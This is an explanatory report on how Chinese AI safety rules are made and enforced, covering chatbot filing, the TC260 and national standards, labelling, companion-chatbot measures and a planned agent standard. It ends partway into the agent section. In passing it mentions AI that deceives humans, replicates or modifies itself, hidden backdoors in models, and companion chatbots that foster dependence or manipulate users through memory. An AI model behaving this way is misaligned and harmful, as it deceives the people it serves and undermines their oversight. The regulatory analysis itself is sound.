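# China's AI safety standards: whether they will tighten and how ready developers are

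## How China makes AI safety rules and makes them binding

China has no single AI act and regulates artificial intelligence through laws, ministry rules and technical standards. Since 2023, companies have had to test a chatbot, write up the results and register the service with the government (known as "filing") before offering it to the Chinese public. In 2026 the authorities began to write mandatory standards for two newer kinds of product: agents, which use software and accounts to carry out tasks with little human direction, and companion chatbots, which imitate a human personality and relationship. The ministry rules tend to be broad, and most of the detail is in the standards. Whether Chinese requirements are getting stricter therefore depends on both the content of the standards and their legal status.

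### Who writes and enforces the rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the most important regulator for a chatbot developer. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes it as the country's most powerful authority over the internet, data and AI. It receives the filings and leads on binding rules for AI services. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity and AI safety standards, does the technical work under the CAC's guidance. By April 2026, TC260 had published over 400 national standards on cybersecurity and data security and was preparing more than 80 others, according to *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (SESEC, 2026), a report by the European standards bodies' resident expert in China. TC260 set up a working group for AI that spring.

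Companies help write the standards they will later have to meet. About forty organisations drafted the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the main chatbot standard. They included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, MiniMax, universities, the national computer emergency response centre and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

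The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) enforces rules on product quality and consumer protection. It also issues national standards jointly with the Standardization Administration of China, after TC260 and other committees draft them.

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees AI as an industry. *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (Yan, 2026) reports that an MIIT official gave that figure at an August press conference, where a vice minister also spoke of ethics reviews in several cities. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project, begun by July, to build tests for problems such as data leaks and hallucinations.

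The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the planning agency, drafts the five-year plans and co-signed the 2023 chatbot rules, but developers do not file with it. The legislature, the National People's Congress, put AI legislation on its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but has not published an official draft, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

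### From law down to guidance

National laws rank highest. China's general statutes on cybersecurity, data and personal information already apply to AI firms, and a grave violation of the Personal Information Protection Law can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover. In 2025 legislators added a clause specifically on AI, Article 20, to the Cybersecurity Law. It commits the state to support AI innovation and to strengthen ethics, risk prevention and security supervision, but Legal 500 finds no detailed compliance duties in it.

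Departmental measures come next. Ministries and agencies issue them without a legislative vote, and they bind firms directly. The CAC and six other departments issued the Interim Measures for generative AI in July 2023, and measures for companion chatbots followed in April 2026. A firm that violates the 2023 measures faces penalties under whichever statute covers the violation. If no statute covers it, regulators can warn or publicly criticise the firm and order it to correct the violation. If the firm refuses or the case is serious, they can suspend the service.

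The National People's Congress' *Standardization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017) makes mandatory national standards, whose numbers begin with GB, binding on firms. Ministries may use these standards to protect health, life and property, national security or the environment, or to meet basic needs of economic and social management. The standards administration vets each proposal, and the State Council approves the text or delegates the approval. Article 25 bars firms from making, selling, importing or providing products or services that don't meet a mandatory standard. Violators face civil liability, penalties under the product quality and consumer protection laws, an entry in their credit record and, if they have committed a crime, prosecution. Exports are a partial exception, since Article 26 leaves their technical requirements to the contract.

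A recommended national standard (GB/T) carries no penalty of its own, and firms may decline to adopt it, though the state encourages them to. However, Article 27 requires firms to announce which standards they follow, and Article 36 makes them liable in civil law if their services fall short of what they announced. A voluntary standard therefore becomes binding on a developer that publicly says it complies.

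TC260 also publishes practice guides and technical documents under its own name. *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?* (Geopolitechs, 2024) calls the technical documents interim "quasi-standards". They can be issued faster than a national standard, which requires an open call for drafting organisations. SESEC explains that TC260 skipped this step for its first chatbot requirements because companies urgently needed something to comply with. It published them in February 2024, whereas the national standard developed from them took effect only in November 2025, 29 months after drafting began. Ignoring a practice guide is not an offence in itself, but a regulator can base a scheme on one. For example, the CAC's planned cybersecurity label for home cameras uses tests from a TC260 practice guide.

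The AI Safety Governance Framework ranks lowest. It catalogues risks and remedies but does not bind firms, so its influence is indirect. Sheehan and Singer treat it as a preview of future standards. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the yearly updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence without issuing new hard law.

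### How a voluntary standard becomes an entry test

On paper, then, a developer could ignore everything below a mandatory standard. In practice the filing procedure makes that very difficult.

The 2023 measures require providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people to carry out a safety assessment and make a filing, but they do not define in any detail what makes a chatbot safe. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, a technical document from February 2024, supplied that detail. The provider, or a third party it hires, assesses the service against every clause and marks each one "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable". The provider then submits the report to the regulator with its filing. TC260 also offered the document to regulators as a reference for judging how safe a service is. The recommended standard of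 2025 likewise supports filing, testing and evaluation, and serves as a reference for regulators and outside evaluators.

A firm can ignore the recommended standard without breaking the law, but it will then lack the evidence the CAC uses to judge filings. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), any model legally launched in China must first be filed and pass the CAC's standards. A firm that ignores the "voluntary" standard therefore risks a delayed or refused launch, which may hurt more than a fine if the firm is racing to release.

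It is harder to know how strictly the CAC applies each clause. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, which translated the 2025 standard, considers it unclear how far the stricter provisions can be enforced when competition is fierce and new models appear quickly. Developers also assess themselves, so they hold much of the evidence.

Requirements do not always get stricter as a document moves toward becoming a national standard. The 2024 technical document required firms that built on another company's foundation model to use one on file with the regulator. Companies and experts objected, and TC260 left this condition out of the draft national standard. According to Geopolitechs' interpretation, the change allowed providers to build on foreign open models such as Llama 3. The draft also loosened the rule on suspending users, replacing a threshold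 of three offending prompts in a row or five in a day with one that each provider sets and publishes.

### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both "safety" and "security", so translators have to choose between them. In AI, the word covers human control over the technology as well as content security and cybersecurity, according to Sixth Tone. The 2025 chatbot standard's own English title uses "security", but CSET chose "safety" because it judged that the text deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems, and less with deliberate sabotage.

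The translation matters because a report that China has strengthened "AI safety" may concern only censorship. The 2025 standard lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", such as incitement to subvert state power. It then covers discrimination, commercial violations and harm to other people's rights. The last two items are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. The list does not mention weapons of mass destruction or loss of control, where people can no longer reliably steer, correct or shut down an AI system.

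One clause in the weaker document of 2024 did mention such dangers. It told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or creating biological or chemical weapons. The clause came with no tests. Ng pointed out in *AI Policy in China*, a talk on the work of the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, that the first draft of the national standard did not specify these long-term risks. The chatbot requirements thus covered frontier risks (large-scale harms from the most capable models) even less as they rose in rank.

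Sheehan and Singer see growing Chinese attention to catastrophic risks, but they too say that the core driver of the country's binding AI rules so far has been control over politically sensitive content. Human Rights in China's *HRIC Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites a study that found that the technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. Regulators could use the same procedure to address other risks. Ng argues that if they came to worry about AI that helps people make biological weapons, they could ask developers to add that danger to the self-assessments they already submit.

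### Five measures of tightening

A requirement can become stricter in one respect while it stands still, or loosens, in another. Five measures keep these changes apart.

- Legal force is the rank of the instrument. The CAC's 2026 proposal to cover the security of agents with a mandatory standard, where a recommended one was possible, is a rise on this measure.
- Scope is the range of products and firms under the rules. It widened in April 2026, when companion chatbots got measures of their own.
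- Depth of testing is how much a developer must examine, and how thoroughly. The 2024 document set a minimum of 2,000 test questions on generated content. The 2025 standard has the same minimum but adds that the questions should cover every language and every type of output that the service offers.
- Enforcement is how often the authorities check and punish. It intensified in 2026, largely because of the labelling rules for AI-generated content, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).
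- The last measure is how early in a model's life the duty applies. Developers must finish a model before they submit it for review, which then takes two to five months, by the estimate in ChinaTalk's *China's AI Landscape*. A duty to notify the regulator before training starts would be a rise.

### The main developers

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed nine leading Chinese AI companies in 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) names them. Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu are large internet groups. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), MiniMax and StepFun are younger companies built around AI models.

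Most of the nine release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's filters. *Red Lines* (2026), an American assessment of the security risks, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable open-weight systems. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) describes DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot as using open-weight models to compete with closed American ones, and *China's open-source bet* adds MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen models to this group. Alibaba kept the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 closed, probably for business reasons in Webster's view, but went back to releasing the weights of its top models with Qwen 3.8.

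StepFun kept its models closed at first and began releasing weights after DeepSeek's R1 model upset the industry in January 2025, according to Interconnects, a newsletter on open models. Tencent also publishes weights, but under unusually strict licences. Baidu's models were once closed too, and it now releases the weights of some flagship models, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025). ByteDance fits this pattern of releasing weights least well. In 2025 it released the weights of a mid-sized model, Seed-OSS, but sold its flagship Doubao models only as a service.

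Filing applies to a service whose provider can filter answers, suspend users and push updates. The original developer can't do any of these things once someone has downloaded the weights and runs the model on their own machines.

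## Tests and labels for chatbots, 2023 to 2025

The filing procedure grew out of a register of recommendation algorithms. Rules from March 2022 made companies register the software that selects what users see in news and video apps, and rules from January 2023 required labels on synthetic media. According to a Carnegie Endowment history of Chinese AI policy, CAC staff learned from this work what information was worth asking companies for and which interventions were technically feasible. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the CAC wrote its first rules for generative AI along the same lines.

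### Softening the 2023 measures

The CAC published draft rules for generative AI services on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May. The final text is dated 10 July and took effect on 15 August. Two English translations, DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023) and AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), show how much changed between the draft and the final text.

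| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Ensure that it is true, accurate, objective and diverse | Take effective measures to improve these qualities |
| Generated content | Must be true and accurate | Take effective measures to make it more accurate and reliable |
| Research and internal use | No exemption | Exempt if the public has no access |
| Safety assessment and filing | All services for the public | Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people |
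| Unlawful output | Filter it, and retrain or otherwise fix the model within three months | Stop and remove it promptly, correct the model and report to the authorities |
| Real-name checks on users | Required | No clause |
| Profiling users from their inputs | Prohibited | No prohibition, but providers may not collect unnecessary personal information |
| Overreliance and addiction | Prevent among all users | Prevent among minors |
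| Penalty where no other law applies, in serious cases | Suspension or termination, plus a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Suspension |

Developers would have found the draft's training-data clause the hardest to comply with. A provider whose data contained falsehoods would have broken the rule however hard it had tried to remove them, and any large model trained on web text takes in some falsehoods. Under the final clause, a provider complies by making a real effort, which it can document. Sun and Zeng, in *China’s Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, describe this as a shift from obligations about outcomes to ones about conduct.

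Some of the deletions matter less than they seem to. The draft's real-name clause, for example, rested on the Cybersecurity Law, which stayed in force. The final text also added requirements that providers report illegal content to the authorities and, during inspections, explain their training data and give technical support. Sun and Zeng think inspectors can therefore demand the data itself, whereas the draft asked only for descriptions. Companies won concessions on accuracy and cost, but the bans on subversive, separatist and other political content survived almost unchanged.

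Lobbying seems to have played a part. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, while Baidu, which had released its Ernie Bot to invited users a month before the draft, quietly pressed for similar changes. Sun and Zeng also see the influence of SenseTime, Megvii, Xiaomi and research institutes linked to the industry ministry. The economy was also weak. Growth had fallen to 3.1% in 2022, and youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023. The planning agency, the NDRC, signed the final measures directly after the CAC, which the Carnegie history takes as a sign of the NDRC's growing influence. Many of the final changes match what the critics had asked for, though none of this proves which argument moved the regulators.

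Before 2023 China had no binding rules written for generative AI, so even the softened measures were stricter in legal force and scope than what came before. They also required the services they covered to complete assessment and filing before launch. However, they were looser than the draft on scope and penalties.

### From the October draft to TC260-003

TC260 published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* on 11 October 2023 and the final version, TC260-003, on 29 February 2024. The final version kept the draft's pass rates and added no new ones, but it changed the related duties.

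Several changes saved developers time or money. The draft required a company to blacklist any data source in which more than 5% of the content was illegal or "unhealthy" (a legal category that includes lesser offences such as vulgar content). ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* (2026) points out that the final version dropped the blacklist. The 5% limit remained, and applied both before and after collection. The draft also told providers to file again with the regulator after an important model update. The final version only requires them to repeat the assessment in-house, which matters a good deal to a company that updates its model every few months. It also replaced the flat ban on erroneous content with a duty to reduce errors by technical means.

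TC260 also turned some numerical requirements into recommendations. The test bank had to hold at least 2,000 questions in the draft, but only "should" hold 2,000 in the final text. Failing to meet a "should" provision does not affect the overall result of the assessment.

Other changes made the document stricter. Providers had to assess whether their supply of chips and software was secure, and to keep their banned keywords and test questions up to date. The document recommended updating keywords weekly and questions monthly, but did not require those intervals.

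### One filing, worked through

The tests in TC260-003 cover the same 31 risks as the 2025 standard.

The company first samples each data source, before and after collecting from it, and rejects any source over the 5% limit. It then assembles a library of about 10,000 keywords and three banks of questions.

The main bank tests whether answers are safe. Of its 2,000 questions, at least 50 should cover each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 should cover each of the other 14. The company can divide the remaining 870 as it likes. A second bank holds at least 500 questions that the chatbot should refuse, and a third holds at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". Without the third bank, a developer could pass by making its chatbot refuse every question about China.

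The company then draws random samples and counts the failures. An item is "clean" if it contains none of the 31 risks.

| Test | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Failures allowed in this example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 documents | 96% clean | 160 |
| Training data, checked with software | 10% of the data, here 1,000,000 documents | 98% clean | 20,000 |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% clean | 100 |
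| Answers, checked with keywords | 1,000 questions | 90% clean | 100 |
| Answers, checked with a classifier | 1,000 questions | 90% clean | 100 |
| Questions to refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 15 answered |
| Questions to answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 15 refused |

Suppose the reviewers find 115 unsafe answers among the 1,000 they read. The pass rate is 88.5%, so the company fails that test. TC260-003 does not require the company's filing to fail as a result. The company marks the item "does not conform", describes what it has tried and sets out a plan for meeting the requirement later. (The October draft did not offer this option for measures that had fallen short.) The overall result drops from "fully met" to "partially met", and the CAC decides what to do.

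Most companies would presumably rather fix the model first. At two minutes per answer, reading 1,000 answers takes about 33 hours, so five reviewers can repeat the test in about a day. Fine-tuning the model might add days or weeks. Three senior people, including the company's legal representative, must sign the report. A failed training-data test could take far more work to fix, because the company may have to filter the data again and then retrain a model that has already learned from it.

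A problem that the regulator finds after submission is likely to take even longer to resolve. If the company has to repeat the whole review, and the second round takes the two to five months that ChinaTalk estimates, one failed sample delays the launch by that long plus the time needed to fix the problem. The CAC may well handle corrections faster than new applications, but it does not publish how long either takes.

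Whether a chatbot passes these tests depends much more on the choice of questions than on chance. The provider writes its own question bank, and 2,000 blunt questions are far easier to answer safely than 2,000 tricky ones. TC260-003 fixes the number of questions for each risk but not their difficulty. Chance matters only near the pass mark. A chatbot that gives unsafe answers to 10% of the questions in the bank will pass a 1,000-question sample slightly more than half the time, while one that does so for 12% will pass only about 3% of the time.

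### How many services have filed, and how long it takes

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reported in *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), the latest of its two-monthly notices, that 1,245 generative AI services had completed a filing by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications had completed registration, a lighter procedure for products that directly call an already filed model. Local CAC offices handle registration, while the national office completes filings. A launched product must display the name of the model it uses and its filing or registration number. The law firm Haldanes also describes a separate filing system for certain algorithms, dating from before ChatGPT, so one service may have to go through both.

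The table's 2025 figures come from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The 2026 figures come from the CAC's notices, partly as reported in Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and Yicai's *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The 2024 figures are the year-end totals minus the 2025 additions.

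| Period | New filings | Total filings | New registrations | Total registrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to end of 2024 | 302 | 302 | 105 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 | 435 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 796 | 46 | 481 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 868 | 49 | 530 |
| May–June 2026 | 120 | 988 | 68 | 598 |
| July–August 2026 | 124 | 1,112 | 133 | 731 |
| September–October 2026 | 133 | 1,245 | 224 | 955 |

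The CAC completed about 37 filings a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026, so the procedure has not closed the market. But the counts don't include application dates, refusals or withdrawals, so they can't show what share of applicants succeed or how long they wait. The rise could reflect faster reviews or more applications.

ChinaTalk's outside estimate of two to five months therefore remains the best available figure. Sun and Zeng cite a report that eleven companies had received approval by 4 September 2023, only 20 days after the measures took effect, but these companies had known the draft since April and the final text since July, so they could have prepared their applications well before August.

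The filing procedure now also covers services other than chatbots on websites. Yicai counted seven services that run on phones among the filings of July and August 2026, and the CAC listed three more in September and October, along with one companion service. Extending a filed service to new devices can involve another filing. In November 2026, Yicai reported that Apple had completed a filing to add tablets and laptops to its Apple Intelligence service in China.

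### The national standard of 2025

TC260 had begun drafting a national standard in June 2023, before the measures were final, and released a version for comment in May 2024. It finished the standard, GB/T 45654-2025, on 25 April 2025, and the standard took effect on 1 November. Becoming a national standard gave the requirements a higher legal rank, but they are recommended rather than mandatory.

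TC260 loosened its numerical requirements in the draft standard, then partly restored them in the final version. The main text of the draft, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), had no pass rate for generated content. The main text of the final version, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), requires that at least 90% of generated content be clean. The other thresholds, such as 96% for training data and 95% for refusals, were requirements in TC260-003 but are now in an appendix marked "for reference". Providers therefore have a somewhat better argument for using other methods, though few are likely to risk it while the CAC judges their filings.

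Testing became more thorough. The 4,000-item manual check now applies separately to each type of training data, so a model trained on text, images, audio and video needs 16,000 items checked. Assessors also check records. For instance, they sample at least 1,000 items that the company collected itself to see whether it logged where and when it got them. Providers must check their models regularly for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave. Models that run on a phone or other device need their own keyword filter, safety logs and a way to receive updates.

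A few requirements became looser. Keyword and classifier checks of answers are now a single test, which cuts the minimum number of sampled questions from 3,000 to 2,000. The duty to assess chip supply, which was still in the 2024 draft, is not in the main text of the final version.

The warning about deceptive AI and biological weapons lasted an even shorter time. According to CSET's translations, the October 2023 draft of the technical document did not include it. TC260 added it to the final text in February 2024, left it out of the first draft of the national standard eleven weeks later and did not restore it to the main text of the 2025 standard. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese institutions that do work similar to the British and American AI safety institutes, instead places the warning in an "initial draft" of the technical document.

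### Records for training data

A companion standard, GB/T 45652-2025, covers the data used to train models. The public draft is the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (April 2024). The final version followed in April 2025 and took effect that November. CSET had not found a public copy of the final text by November 2025, so some details may differ from the draft.

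Under the draft, a developer must record where every piece of data came from. The record includes the address of each web page; the name, seller and contract for each purchased dataset; and the user's identification number and consent for anything a user typed. The developer must also scan the data for 29 of the 31 listed risks (the other two concern inaccurate and unhelpful answers) and protect it with access controls and encryption.

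A developer that fine-tunes its model on text from another AI system must record which model and version produced the text and when the developer obtained it. Chinese regulators could use these records to check whether a company had trained on a competitor's output, although the draft gives no sign that TC260 intended this.

This standard affects an earlier stage of development than the chatbot tests do. A company can write its question banks shortly before filing, but it can't easily reconstruct the origins of billions of documents after training. In practice, it has to begin complying when it collects the data, although it does not have to notify anyone before training starts.

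### Labels become mandatory

Labelling requirements gained the most legal force. The 2023 measures only referred providers to the existing rules on synthetic media. TC260 then wrote a practice guide and, in its October 2023 draft of the chatbot requirements, told providers to follow it. The guide covered five kinds of label, including on-screen notices, hidden watermarks and information stored in the file. In the final version, TC260-003, the committee dropped the list and told providers only to comply with national regulations and standards on labelling.

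In September 2024 the authorities published drafts of a mandatory standard and of measures on labelling. The standard, GB 45438-2025, was finalised in February 2025, and both texts took effect on 1 September 2025. They require two kinds of label. One must be visible or audible. For example, the height of a notice on an AI-generated image must be at least 5% of the length of the image's shortest side, and a notice in a video must last at least two seconds. The other label is hidden in the file's metadata, identifies the content as AI-generated and names the service that produced it. Platforms that distribute content have to check for this hidden label and warn users when they find it.

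This tightened the rules by making labelling methods that had been guidance legally binding, and by covering platforms that spread content as well as companies that generate it. The standard does not require anyone to test a model for dangerous abilities. It also leaves a gap, since someone who runs an open-weight model privately can leave the labels off. Enforcement followed within months. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026) lists a CAC campaign in February 2026 against false content spread without AI labels.

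### What rose, and how fast

| Document | Public draft | Final version | In force | Main tightening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Measures | April 2023 | July 2023 | August 2023 | Legal force, scope, duty at launch |
| TC260-003 | October 2023 | February 2024 | Usable on release | Depth of testing |
| GB/T 45652-2025, training data | April 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | Depth of testing, earlier record-keeping |
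| GB/T 45654-2025, chatbots | May 2024 | April 2025 | November 2025 | Legal rank, depth of testing |
| GB 45438-2025, labels | September 2024 | February 2025 | September 2025 | Legal force, scope |

The mandatory labelling standard took effect about a year after its public draft, while the two recommended standards took about a year and a half. A higher legal rank did not mean a longer wait, which is relevant to forecasts of later rules. Developers had at least six months between the final text of each national standard and the day it took effect, compared with five weeks for the 2023 measures.

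## Mandatory standards for companion chatbots and AI agents, January to August 2026

In the chatbot tests of 2023 to 2025, a reviewer reads an answer and decides whether it is acceptable. These tests work badly for companion chatbots, which can make a lonely user dependent on them over several months without producing an unlawful sentence. The tests work even worse for agents, which may give harmless answers while paying the wrong person. In December 2025 the CAC published draft rules on how companion chatbots behave, and by April 2026 TC260 was discussing one mandatory standard for companion chatbots and another for agents.

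### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The amended Cybersecurity Law, with its new Article 20 on AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Singh, in *China moves to boost AI oversight with focus on safety, data protection*, legislators first reviewed the amendment in September 2025 and adopted it at their second review in late October, although Chinese bills typically go through three.

Article 20 of the Cybersecurity Law does not require developers to do anything specific, so the law's higher penalties probably matter more to them. China Briefing reports that penalties rose for violations involving data handling, prohibited content and transfers of data abroad. Chatbot providers can also face these heavier fines, because China's AI measures refer violations to existing statutes first.

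### A working group for AI standards

TC260 announced its AI safety working group, WG9, on 20 March 2026, as Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) reports. The group first met in Zhuhai during a week of TC260 meetings that ended on 3 April. Its chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. SESEC counted 89 member organisations in April, including the Chinese businesses of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell, Siemens and Fujifilm. Members can see and discuss draft standards early, which is useful to foreign firms because a mandatory standard can keep their products out of the Chinese market.

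At the first meeting, the group discussed eight proposals for new projects, five standards already under way, and the two mandatory standards, one for companion chatbots and one for agents. The second meeting, in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May, drew over 350 people from more than 200 organisations and covered 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026).

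*重磅！六大领域 AI 安全标准即将公开征求意见* (每日新闻摘录, 2026) reports that in July the members voted to send six guidance documents out for public comment. The documents cover AI in broadcasting, education, finance, health, emergency management and government services, and will not bind anyone directly. The two mandatory standards are therefore a small part of the group's work, though companies have the most reason to argue about them.

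### The companion-chatbot measures

The CAC published its draft measures on companion chatbots, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）* (2025), on 27 December 2025 and took comments until 25 January. Five departments issued the final text on 10 April 2026, and it took effect on 15 July. It applies to services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and manner of speaking to offer the public continuing emotional interaction.

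A provider must assess the safety of its service before launch and send the report to the provincial office of the CAC. It must do both again if it adds companion features, if new technology changes the service significantly, or when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers the training data, how long people use the service, users' ages, and how well the provider recognises and handles a user in crisis. App stores must check that a provider has completed the assessment before they list its app.

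Other duties apply during the conversation, and Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) goes through them article by article. The provider must tell users that they are talking to an AI and, after every two hours of continuous use, remind them how long they have spent. When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not try to prolong the conversation. If a user shows extreme emotion, the chatbot must produce calming content and encourage them to seek help. If the user is clearly about to attempt suicide or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact.

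The measures also ban providers from pandering to users so much that users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. A provider can break this rule even if no single reply does, so checking replies individually would miss many violations.

The text changed a good deal between the draft and the final version. The law firm City-Yuwa translated the full final version into Japanese as *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026).

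| Subject | Draft, December 2025 | Final text, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Services covered | Emotional interaction with a simulated human personality | Only continuing emotional interaction; customer service, work assistants and education are exempt if they do not involve it |
| Minors | Guardian must consent to emotional companionship | No virtual partners or relatives for minors; guardian must consent to other companion services for children under 14 |
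| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | No such ban, but guidance and risk warnings |
| User who announces a suicide attempt | A person takes over the conversation, and the provider alerts a guardian or emergency contact | The provider intervenes, for example by offering help, and alerts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all of this data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
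| First stage with safety duties | Design | Deployment |
| Serious safety risk | Restrict or stop the service, keep records and report to the authorities | Restrict or stop the service and keep records |
| Fines where no other law applies | None | 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or up to 200,000 if someone's life or health suffers |

The exemptions spare most general-purpose assistants, provided they stay out of continuing emotional interaction. Dropping the human takeover saves providers a lot of money, since a popular app would have needed trained staff at all hours. The change from design to deployment is easy to overlook, but it means that the general safety duties now begin later in the product's life. (A separate article still covers training data.)

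Two changes, however, made the rules stricter. The ban on virtual partners for minors is stricter than a consent rule because parents can't waive it. The CAC also added fines, which it had removed from the final chatbot measures in 2023. The fines are small, and an order to stop the service is a much greater threat. China Briefing reports that agencies charge 15,000 to 80,000 yuan to prepare one generative AI filing, so even the highest fine would cost about as much as a few filings.

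### What companies objected to

The best-documented objection concerned training data. ChinAI translated a commentary by Chen He, a data compliance manager at a large securities firm, who expected AI companies to oppose the draft collectively. Under the 2025 chatbot standard, a company can train on users' conversations by default, as long as users can reach the opt-out switch within four clicks. The draft would have required separate consent from each user. Chen He asked readers whether they would agree if ByteDance's Doubao app showed them the request as soon as they opened it. Presumably many would refuse, and ByteDance would lose conversations that it uses to improve its models.

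The final text largely removed this problem for ordinary conversations. A provider needs separate consent only if the data is sensitive personal information, which legally includes health information and financial accounts. This change helps companion services less than general assistants, because people tell companions about their illnesses and debts. The provider has to find these messages and either keep them out of the training data or ask for separate consent.

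Jeffrey Ding predicted in ChinAI that the CAC would also weaken the requirement for training data that reflects "core socialist values". The CAC did so only in part. Its final text no longer calls for datasets that embody traditional Chinese culture, but the data must still conform to core socialist values. As in 2023, companies won more concessions on cost than on political requirements.

Chen He, who does not work for an AI developer, was predicting what companies would ask for. His commentary does not show which firms lobbied the CAC or how hard. The change on consent matches what he expected, but the CAC could have had its own reasons for it, such as the difficulty of policing consent across hundreds of services.

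### A standard for emotional dependence

The measures leave the tests to a mandatory standard, which TC260 began developing alongside the measures. SESEC describes a proposal with a basic and an enhanced level, covering data security, content safety and risk management. Participants disagreed about how to prevent overreliance, how finely to classify services, how to protect children and how users should delete a chatbot's memory of them. The drafters then had to revise the proposal to fit the final measures. WG9's leaders expect the standard to be approved in April 2027, nine months after the measures took effect.

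Until then, providers must comply with duties for which there is no agreed compliance test. Fan Kefeng, deputy head of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, called for supporting standards as the measures took effect, according to Xinhua's *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (2026).

Some duties are easy to test. An inspector can use an app for two hours and see whether the reminder appears. Measuring whether a chatbot panders "excessively" is much harder. *拟人化互动服务的技术标准与法律法规如何衔接* (Ma Yufei, 2026) gives three reasons why companion services don't fit the older rules. First, the provider designs a personality that shapes every conversation but is not itself content. Second, the effect of an emotional reply depends on its timing, frequency and intensity. Third, the chatbot's long-term memory accumulates knowledge of a person's weaknesses, which the chatbot could use to manipulate them. A useful test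 would therefore probably have to follow real or simulated users over many sessions, which would cost far more than reading 1,000 answers.

Ma also asks which company should have to meet the standard. One firm may train the model, another fine-tune it, a third run the app and a fourth sell the toy or phone it runs on. The measures place most duties on the service provider, which may not be able to change the underlying model.

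The industry ministry, MIIT, has since applied the same concerns to hardware. In December 2026 it proposed nine mandatory standards for humanoid robots, including one on ethical design. According to Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026), that standard would limit excessive emotional companionship and require a single control to switch off a robot's emotional mode.

### The proposed standard for agents

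The agent standard is further from completion. The Standardization Administration of China (2026) approved the project on 27 June 2026 and allowed 18 months for it, so it is due around the end of 2027. This was the longest period for any of the 29 mandatory projects in the same notice, most of which cover products such as woodworking machines, farm equipment and electric wheelchairs. China Mobile leads the drafting with the China Electronics Standardization Institute and the national computer emergency response centre.

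The standard would cover agents that run on phones, computers, wearables or in the cloud and can use system functions or local tools to carry out a user's request. Manufacturers, developers and operators would all have duties, from design through to maintenance. SESEC lists the main subjects. They are easier to follow with an example, such as a phone agent that someone asks to book a train and a hotel. (The example is only an illustration, because the drafters still have to settle the tests.)

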